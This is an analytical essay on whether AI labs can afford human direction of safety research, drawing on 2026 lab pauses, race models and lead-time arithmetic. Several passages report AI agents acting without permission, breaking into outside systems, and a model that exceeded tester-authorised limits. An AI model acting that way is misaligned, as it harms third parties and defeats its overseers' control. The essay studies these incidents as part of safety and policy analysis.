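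### What an accident costs

A safety failure can delay a lab more than the oversight that might have prevented it. If human direction slows research by 5%, a lab loses about two and a half weeks of work a year. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after a safety incident, and it stopped again in September. Preventing one such two-week stoppage a year would save nearly as much time as the human direction takes.

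However, human direction of safety research might not have prevented those incidents. OpenAI responded mainly by tightening containment and monitoring of its agents, and a lab can fail at both even if its staff understand every safety experiment. Human direction would do more to prevent a lab from trusting a flawed safety result and training or releasing a model because of it.

Legal costs are another reason to be careful. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI may defeat them. But if a court examines a lab's culture, records that people understood and approved its safety work could help its defence, and records of employees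 clicking "accept" on work they hadn't read could hurt it.

Anthropic has warned investors about several other costs of an accident. It may have to withdraw or retrain models that customers are already using, according to The New Republic, and it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. These risks should make a lab cautious, but only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company, further harm to other people doesn't add to its financial losses.

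A careful lab also doesn't get all the benefits of its caution. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic expects that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. If so, one lab's caution also protects its rivals, but an incident at a rival could still hurt the careful lab. Caution may therefore be worthwhile for the public even if it isn't for the lab that exercises it.

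Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. In an interview on Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes listed slower deployments and damage to business customers' trust among the likely consequences of AI incidents. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is both a safety problem and a bad product, so research that keeps it within them should help sales. Some safety tools also help with ordinary engineering. According to ITPro, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI debug models during training and check their alignment.

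Customers can only reward the safety they notice. A business will notice if an agent deletes its files, but it can't tell whether a model hid its aims during a test at the lab. Human judgement matters most for questions like the latter, so the market probably pays least for the safety research that most needs people. Some buyers may also dislike a cautious supplier. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of Claude.

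### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work or held back a model after AI systems in training or testing acted without permission, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does.

| Lab | When | What stopped | For how long |
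|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Summer; described 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Announced by 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No end date announced |
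| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It gave the restart date of its largest run in *Path to Astra* (2026). Altman, its chief executive, said the pause would affect later releases but new models were still coming soon, according to Liu. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, began reaching customers on 3 September. Four days later it tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of benchmark results, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). Demand for Astra contributed to a shortage that made OpenAI close ChatGPT Pro sign-ups.

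OpenAI's finances also seemed to improve. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, roughly its current rate of sales scaled up to a year, was close to $70 billion. The Business Times had put it above $40 billion in mid-August. Such a large increase in about six weeks is reason to doubt the figures, particularly since OpenAI's second-quarter revenue comes to only about $27 billion a year. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was also trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

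The August pause may still have set the lab back. Astra was nearly ready when the pause began, so its success reflects earlier training. A pause in reinforcement learning hurts the models due out months later, and by then the lab has made so many other decisions that nobody can tell how much of the harm came from the pause.

Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its revenue grew 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, to $16.96 billion, while it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The pauses may have hurt Anthropic, but thezvi blames its models, writing that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while Astra was impressive. PitchBook was already discussing Opus 4.8 in June, so the trouble probably began before the pauses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Artificial Analysis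 ranked it first a week later.

OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence of a competitive disadvantage. The company said the pause came at a competitive cost, Business Standard reported. It had tied the restart to better safeguards instead of a date, but by 18 November it was describing frontier training in the present tense, so the pause had probably ended by then. In late October, thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and was still waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5.5 had come out a few days before OpenAI announced the pause, so the pause didn't cause OpenAI to lose first place, though it may well have delayed OpenAI's attempt to regain it.

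OpenAI also had a reason to emphasise the competitive disadvantage. It made the claim while calling for common standards that would stop labs from gaining an advantage over more careful rivals, and the case for such standards is stronger if acting alone puts a lab at a disadvantage. The claim may still be true, but an estimate of lost sales would be more convincing.

OpenAI gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within the limits of what testers had authorised it to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back, and conceded that its safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The company lost whatever the release would have earned beyond GPT-6 Astra's sales and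 avoided whatever harm the model would have done to customers, but outsiders can't quantify either.

Some pauses may not have been sacrifices. Liu reported that, after the August announcement, some online commenters suspected labs could cite safety to explain disappointing training runs. Outsiders can do little to check this. If a lab had commercial reasons to stop anyway, the fact that it lost little doesn't show how much a lab would lose by pausing out of caution.

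The pauses are weak evidence for other reasons too. Both labs paused during the same summer, so neither paused while its main rival carried on as usual. Demand was growing so quickly that a lab could lose market share and still sell more than before. OpenAI's revenue figures come from leaks, not audited accounts. Above all, the pauses lasted weeks, while keeping humans in charge of safety research would slow a lab for as long as the policy lasted.

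### Is any delay fatal?

According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and it won't slow down on its own. Martin describes a similar fear at Anthropic and OpenAI, where neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Anthropic has since seemed somewhat more willing to slow down than this suggests. On 30 November it announced that it would delay its next big training run by at least six weeks.

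If every delay were fatal, a lab that fell behind would lose customers it couldn't win back. Anthropic's third quarter is evidence against this. Even though its models disappointed people, the company took in $5.4 billion more than in the previous quarter and was back in first place by the end of September. Anthropic fell behind in quality rather than delaying deliberately, but customers judge both by comparing the models they can buy.

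The argument against slowing down would be much stronger if recursive self-improvement made a leading lab's advantage grow by itself. A six-week gap could then become a six-month one, and a short delay could ruin a lab's competitive position. If this were already happening, one lab should be pulling away from the rest, but none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long, and open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. METR's evidence of faster research at Anthropic is recent, however, so this pattern may not last.

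The opposite claim, that caution helps a lab compete, also needs better evidence. Amodei considered a speed limit on AI that the United States and its adversaries would all accept. He wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A lab that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so applying his argument to that lab would require further evidence.

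To show that caution is profitable, a comparison of labs with different levels of oversight would have to find that the more careful ones had fewer or less costly accidents. Those labs would also have to save more from this than they lost in sales by being slower. No such comparison exists, and the record of 2026 offers little early support for the claim. Anthropic has made safety central to its brand, yet it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Mills reported.

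On this evidence, a lab near the front with more demand than it can serve can probably accept a delay of a few weeks without losing its competitive position. Keeping humans in charge of safety research would put that position at greater risk, because the lab would lose some time to its rivals every year, including years when customers had plenty of good models to choose from.

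## What do race models predict about how much oversight labs keep?

The time a lab loses by keeping people in charge matters mainly if rivals use it to get ahead, so the lab's best choice depends on what its rivals choose. Game theorists model technology races using a few quantities and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.

### How a follower limits the leader's safety

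*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

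A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe, from not at all at *e* = 0 to as much as it would mind a disaster at *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader picks safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. Or the follower can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, win the race, and have a chance of success just below *s* − *d*. It will undercut the leader if

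*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it keeps a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5 it keeps 0.4, and with enmity of 0.2 or less it can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues write the lead as Δ and get the same result, Δ/*e*.

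The more capable team wins in all of these cases, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, but the race makes the winner less safe.

### Safety as human oversight

If *s* stands for how much human direction a lab keeps in its safety research, the model predicts that the leader will keep only as much as its lead allows. If full human direction would set the leader back ten months compared with full automation, a two-month lead makes *d* 0.2, and at maximum enmity the leader keeps a fifth of its human direction. If the delay were only three months, the same lead would let it keep two thirds. The delay grows as AI gets faster, so on this reading a leader will give up oversight over time even if its lead in months never changes.

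Enmity between labs has at least two sources, lost business and a lab's belief that it would handle powerful AI more responsibly than its rivals. That belief gives even a careful lab a reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a two-player model of the race to artificial general intelligence, calls a similar problem the "Saviour's Trap" and suggests it could arise when players invest different amounts in safety research.

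The comparison between safety and oversight is imperfect. The model uses one number for both the time precautions take and the protection they give, but spot checks can save most of the time and keep much of the protection. In the model, dropping precautions always makes a team faster, which probably isn't yet true of removing people from research. A lab can also cause harm without winning the race, as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed.

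A bigger problem is that the model equates zero safety with certain disaster, which few people who favour automated safety research expect. Suppose instead that fully automated research gives a 90% chance of a safe outcome and fully human-directed research 98%. The follower then gives up very little safety by removing its people, and will do so unless it hardly minds losing. At a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can now keep only 0.2 of its oversight, down from 0.4 in the original model, because at 0.2 the follower would lose even with no oversight. A leader can therefore keep less oversight when its rivals think automation is fairly safe, whether or not they are right.

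### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. They then compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capabilities (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everybody's |
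|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the danger. When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the runner-up, and that gap tends to shrink as more teams join. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) reaches the compatible result that fragmentation moves a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed. The exception in the table is at µ = 8, where going from two teams to five slightly lowers the risk if teams know only their own capabilities. There, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

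The same reasoning explains why knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous. A strong team that knows only its own capability assumes it is probably well ahead, so it stays careful. If it learns that a rival is just behind, it has to cut its precautions however strong it is. Close seconds are common, whereas it is rare for every team to be weak. But Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity and µ are both low, as in the last row, teams that know only their own capabilities are more dangerous than teams that know everybody's.

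### Choices that labs can revisit

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once. Real labs can change course when a rival does, which makes information more useful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a top speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

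Their results depend on how large this risk is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its rival's capability reduces it. If the risk is constant above the threshold, there are two cutoffs:

| Risk of disaster | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, because racing flat out forever is no longer an equilibrium |

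Pacing means the firms stay level with the safety threshold once both have reached it. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm's future, relative to its starting profit, is worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. Both firms would rather they both paced, but a firm that slows down against a rival that will race regardless only falls behind.

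Firms keep pacing because they expect a rival to respond if they speed up. Fudenberg and Koh show that secrecy weakens this deterrent when the risk is between the cutoffs. A firm whose new models stay hidden until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival notices. In the same example, a firm that could race forever without its rival noticing would get 0.42, more than it gets by pacing. Between the cutoffs, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough, while above the upper cutoff it can last however long the delay is.

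This conflicts with the 2013 result, but the newer model is probably the better guide for frontier labs, since they revisit their plans every few months. The delay that causes problems in that model is also real, because labs use new AI systems internally before releasing them. Still, the older result is a reason for labs to be careful about what they reveal. It concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, and a lab could let rivals see how much human oversight it keeps without telling them how close they are to overtaking it.

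Fudenberg and Koh's model also provides an argument against human direction. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay level with the threshold can advance more quickly. With a constant risk of 0.6 and the same α and β, the firms can settle into pacing when *g*, the speed of safety progress, is 0.5. If *g* falls to 0.25, the lower cutoff rises to 0.75 and only racing is left. If keeping people in charge halved the speed of safety research, it could therefore end the restraint it was meant to support. This argument holds only if the faster, automated results are sound. The model also treats *g* as fixed, so neither firm can choose to invest more in safety.

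### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint unless it expects the other to race. An agreement needs penalties to hold in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it may be enough for each side to be confident that the other will show restraint.

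In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) shows that the same race can be either game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but imposes an expected harm of *r* on both. At one extreme, the harms add up, so each player suffers an expected harm of 2*r* if both start. At the other, a second start adds no harm, as when the technology either destroys everyone or is harmless no matter who builds it.

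The game can be reread with removing people from safety research in place of starting recursive self-improvement:

| Expected harm *r* | If harms add up | If a second lab adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both automate, and both gain | Both automate, and both gain |
| 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both automate, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither automates, whatever the other does | Stag hunt |

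A lab whose rivals have already automated gains 1 by automating too. If doing so would add more than 1 to the harm it expects to suffer, it does better to keep people in charge. If its rivals' AI would cause the same catastrophe anyway, the lab's own automation adds no harm, and keeping people in charge only slows it down. Human direction can therefore survive alongside automated rivals when the main danger is separate accidents at each lab, such as a model that damages its own developer's systems. It is much harder to sustain when the main danger is one shared catastrophe, which is what many advocates of human direction worry about most.

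Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. He also has a reason to put *r* high. He thinks fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that will do it is the last alignment work that people do.

In the stag hunt, a lab has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general rule that a lab should cooperate if the expected value of cooperating, averaged over what the other side might do, is higher than that of defecting. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps its people in charge. In Conitzer's game, the lab's payoff from restraint is −*r* if the rival automates and 0 otherwise, an average of −*r*(1 − *p*). Its payoff from automating is 1 − *r* either way. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is greater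 than 1/*r*, so a lab that fears automation more, and has a higher *r*, needs less confidence in its rival. It needs to be more than 67% confident at *r* = 1.5, but only more than 20% at *r* = 5.

Askell and colleagues use their rule to derive five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger benefit when both companies cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse result when both defect. Several of these can be changed. For example, liability for accidents reduces the gain from cutting corners, and customers who pay more for safe products reduce the loss from being careful alone. Companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete to build the better model. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to respond later.

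Labs in a stag hunt could settle on the worse outcome out of habit. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. They have always lit small candles, and when only large ones are on sale, they light those instead, since each expects the other to do so and the house would then burn down anyway. Labs used to handing more work to AI each year could similarly slide into automating safety research.

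### How much speed the unsafe lab gains

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how large the risk has to be before developers choose safety. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the model, an unsafe team works *v* times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*.

When the final prize is close and far larger than the income along the way, two safe teams can each expect half of it. Two unsafe teams also split the prize equally, but they reach it *v* times as fast, and each loses its share with probability *p*. The safe teams therefore expect more per unit of time when 1 > *v*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

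A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, again *v* times as fast and with probability 1 − *p*. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, a safe team does better on average only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). Between the two thresholds, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but teams copy the more successful ones and all become unsafe.

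Han and colleagues use *v* = 1.5 as their main example, which puts this dilemma between risks of 33% and 78%. Setting *v* to a fully automated rival's advantage over a lab that reserves a tenth of the work for people, as Amdahl's law gives it, produces these thresholds:

| Speed of AI on its share | Rival's advantage (*v*) | All would gain from safety above a risk of | Teams choose safety above a risk of |
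|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | 1.4 | 29% | 76% |
| 20 times | 2.9 | 66% | 89% |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 91% | 97% |

On these numbers, labs in a short race would remove people from their research unless doing so were almost certain to ruin them. The middle column shouldn't be taken as advice, because the model includes only the racers' own payoffs, so a 60% chance of ruin counts as acceptable if the prize comes fast enough. The public shares the harm but gets only part of the prize, so it would presumably set the limit much lower.

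In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and careful teams usually do better. In Han and colleagues' model, when the risk is 60%, unsafe teams dominate short races and safe teams dominate long ones. The chance of getting caught also matters in long races, because an unsafe team loses its income for any round in which others discover it. Labs with paying customers are in something like a long race, unless their leaders believe that recursive self-improvement will soon decide the outcome. That belief may reduce oversight as much as any actual change in technology.

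The dilemma gets worse with more teams, since a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the model to networks of unequal teams and suggests that well-chosen interventions on a minority can influence the rest. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of later versions of the model, reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour can suppress useful innovation, but that punishing only teams that break a voluntary commitment reduces unsafe behaviour without this side effect.

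### When safety research changes the race

All these models treat safety mostly as a competitive disadvantage. Safety research also changes how dangerous it is to race, and this can backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies rival states that can deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. When the rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may lead them to stop holding back, which offsets some or all of the safety benefit.

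A lab could make the same mistake with human oversight. Suppose it keeps people in charge because its chance of a serious failure is 5% with them and would be 20% under full automation. Better monitoring then cuts the risk of full automation to 10%, and the lab considers that low enough to switch. Its chance of a serious failure has doubled from 5% to 10%, even though its safety research succeeded. If the monitoring had cut the risk to 2%, switching would have made the lab safer. Modest progress on safety can therefore be more dangerous than no progress or a lot of progress.

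Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also disagree with the 2013 model about close races. They predict that when two states are highly hostile and the one behind is still fairly capable, it gambles on unsafe technology to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. With less hostility, it waits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for worrying about those who trail, as its title states, though players in a game have much less to lose than a lab. Handing the decision to AI might not help either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used a race in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, and found that leading language models followed extreme policies while people varied more.

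Labs can also share what they learn about safety, which the 2013 model leaves out. If a shared method cuts the delay from full human direction from ten months to five, a two-month lead covers 0.4 of the delay instead of 0.2, and at maximum enmity the leader can keep twice as much oversight. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a leader can sometimes get a follower to hold back on one dangerous technology in exchange for other discoveries, without needing an outside enforcer.

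The most important assumption in these models may be that somebody wins. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies arriving later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Even full automation might not end the race. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes full automation from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Without that acceleration, a lab that loses this year's race can try again next year, so it has less reason to mind a rival's win. In the 2013 model, this means lower enmity, and the leader can keep more of its people in charge.

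## How much of a lead can be spent on human judgment?

A lab that is ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while without falling behind. Spending a lead means using that time for safety work instead of moving further ahead. A lab can do this alone, without an agreement or a law, so it is the simplest way to keep people in charge despite the slowdown. But a lead runs out, and human direction keeps slowing the lab for as long as the policy lasts.

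### Burning the lead

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out the options in an essay called *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The plans differ in how much political will they assume and how much time they buy. Greenblatt later co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises the plans in that scenario, which include an extra Plan S. They come to roughly this:

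| Plan | What happens | Who has to be willing | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down and verify that both do | Both governments | About ten years in the scenario |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects | The American government | As long as the sabotage works |
| C | The leader "burns the lead" | The leader | Roughly the size of its lead |
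| D | Everyone races to superintelligence | Nobody | None |
| S | Everyone shuts frontier development down | Every country that could build it | As long as the shutdown holds |

A lab that keeps people in charge of safety research while its rivals automate is following Plan C, even if it doesn't use the name, and has far less time than Plan A would give it. In reply to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its co-authors pointed to the team's roadmap for aligning AI, which takes the Plan C perspective and assumes much less lead time. One phase of that roadmap is called "handoff", meaning the team would use a short lead to prepare for AI to take over the work. A limited lead might be long enough for that preparation, which a lab can finish, but keeping people in charge has no end date.

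Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes an imaginary developer, Magma, that wants only to prevent a takeover by AI or by people and has to divide limited resources between several goals over time. Magma may take dangerous actions if they serve that aim. Presumably this includes building more capable models to stay ahead, so even a lab that cares only about safety might refuse to spend its whole lead.

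Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, doubts that more time would be enough. In comments that thezvi quotes, he expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers, and to press on when they should back off. If he is right that they would press on, extra months of human judgment would help little unless the people making the judgments can also stop the next model.

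### How long a lead lasts

Let *L* be the lead, in months of progress at some reference pace. Rivals move at *g* times that pace and the lab at *v* times. After *t* months the lab has advanced by *vt* and its rivals by *gt*, so the lead has shrunk to *L* − (*g* − *v*)*t*. It is gone after

*L* / (*g* − *v*)

months. With a lead of three months and rivals at twice the reference pace, a lab that stops completely has 1.5 months before they catch up. If it slows to 1.5 times the reference pace, it has six. For the same three-month lead, the formula gives these times in months:

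| Rivals' pace | Lab stops | Lab goes half as fast as rivals | Lab goes 90% as fast as rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Each time rivals double their pace, the lead lasts half as long. The lead lasts far longer if the lab slows slightly than if it stops, but slowing slightly also gives the lab less extra time for safety work each month.

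Keeping humans in charge slows a lab but doesn't stop it, so how long its lead lasts depends on how much faster a fully automated rival would move. In the earlier example, the lab moves 1.9 times as fast as people working alone. If the lab spends most of its time waiting for experiments, a fully automated rival moves 2.3 times as fast as people alone, and a three-month lead lasts about seven months. If the lab spends most of its time on work reserved for people, the rival moves 6.9 times as fast as people alone, and the same lead lasts 18 days.

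If rivals are permanently faster, any lead eventually runs out, and the lab then falls further behind every month. The lab needs to find a way to regain its lead, needs its rivals to slow down too, or has to bring the difference in speed close to zero.

It makes no sense to state a lead in months without giving the rival's pace, because a faster rival closes the same capability gap sooner. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rival would need about six months to gain 8 points at Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, but a little over three at 28.8 points a year, Anthropic's rate from Opus 4.5 onwards.

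If a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader three months later, the leader can stop for three months before the rival catches up, however fast both were moving. Faster automation shortens that pause only if the gap in capability doesn't widen as the pace rises. The gap will fail to widen if rivals can copy the leader or if they automate sooner, and both are likely when the leader is the one keeping people in charge.

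### The size of real leads

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that leading American labs are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier itself.

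A lab worried about losing customers has to measure its lead against its nearest competitor, which gives it a few months at most. If the US government is worried about China, it could let all American labs slow down together and use the longer US lead over China. A single lab can't use that lead alone, because its American rivals would pass it long before Chinese labs did.

The time a lab spends in first place on a public ranking is a bad measure of its lead. If two labs progress at the same rate and each releases a model every four months, with their releases two months apart, first place will change hands six times a year. Each lab will hold it for two months at a time, although neither is ahead. Something like this may explain the quick changes at the top of the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026.

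Rankings of released models also leave out the models that labs use only internally. They could not have accounted for the unreleased Claude models behind the speed-up that METR measured. Anthropic knows about its own unreleased models but not about OpenAI's. If it plans a three-month pause because it believes it is three months ahead, but its lead is really one month, it will be behind for the last two months of the pause. A sensible lab would therefore plan a pause shorter than its apparent lead.

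In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude but kept testing it instead of releasing it, because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI surprised Anthropic by launching ChatGPT some three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning*. Amodei told the magazine he suspected that the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

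Anthropic similarly held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and, in Amodei's words, likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. But a lab that delays a release can keep using the model in its own research, so Anthropic's research lead may have grown while it gave up part of its commercial lead.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

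On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay that does affect research. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if safety and security work isn't far enough along by then. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies need to "slow down enough" to proceed safely, though Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He said that no incident had prompted the decision (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*).

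If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the delay sets back everything it does by six weeks, it loses nearly half its lead. The same delay is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese labs. Both estimates are probably too high, because only pre-training stopped. Researchers can keep improving methods and existing models during the delay, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If Anthropic had no lead in research to begin with, the delay meant falling behind or choosing to stay behind.

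Tech Trenches, a critical blog, doubts that the delay is significant. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to start. Anthropic had also told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The early disclosure doesn't make the delay any shorter, but it does mean that the six weeks were not a new sacrifice on top of the one investors already knew about.

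People can do a lot of work in six weeks if many of them can share it. A hundred people, fewer than Anthropic is moving to safety and security, put in about 3,000 working days in that time. Much of what Mathur lists is security engineering. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. Some of the work depends more on judgment, such as deciding, before a new algorithm is used in training, whether it would make a model harder to monitor. Extra staff help less with that kind of work. If each answer determines the next question, six weeks may be enough for only two or three rounds.

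Amodei wants more than six weeks. In September he wrote that current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Six weeks is about an eighth of a year, and a lab with a lead of a few months could not gain the rest of that time by itself.

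Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, Business Standard reported. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen it, and he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The 14-day wait uses up very little of a lead, because capabilities researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model would make their research 25% faster, they get through work during the wait that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so they lose 2.8 days. If it would double their speed, they lose a week. The wait sets them back most when each model is a big improvement over the last, which is also when people have the most to check.

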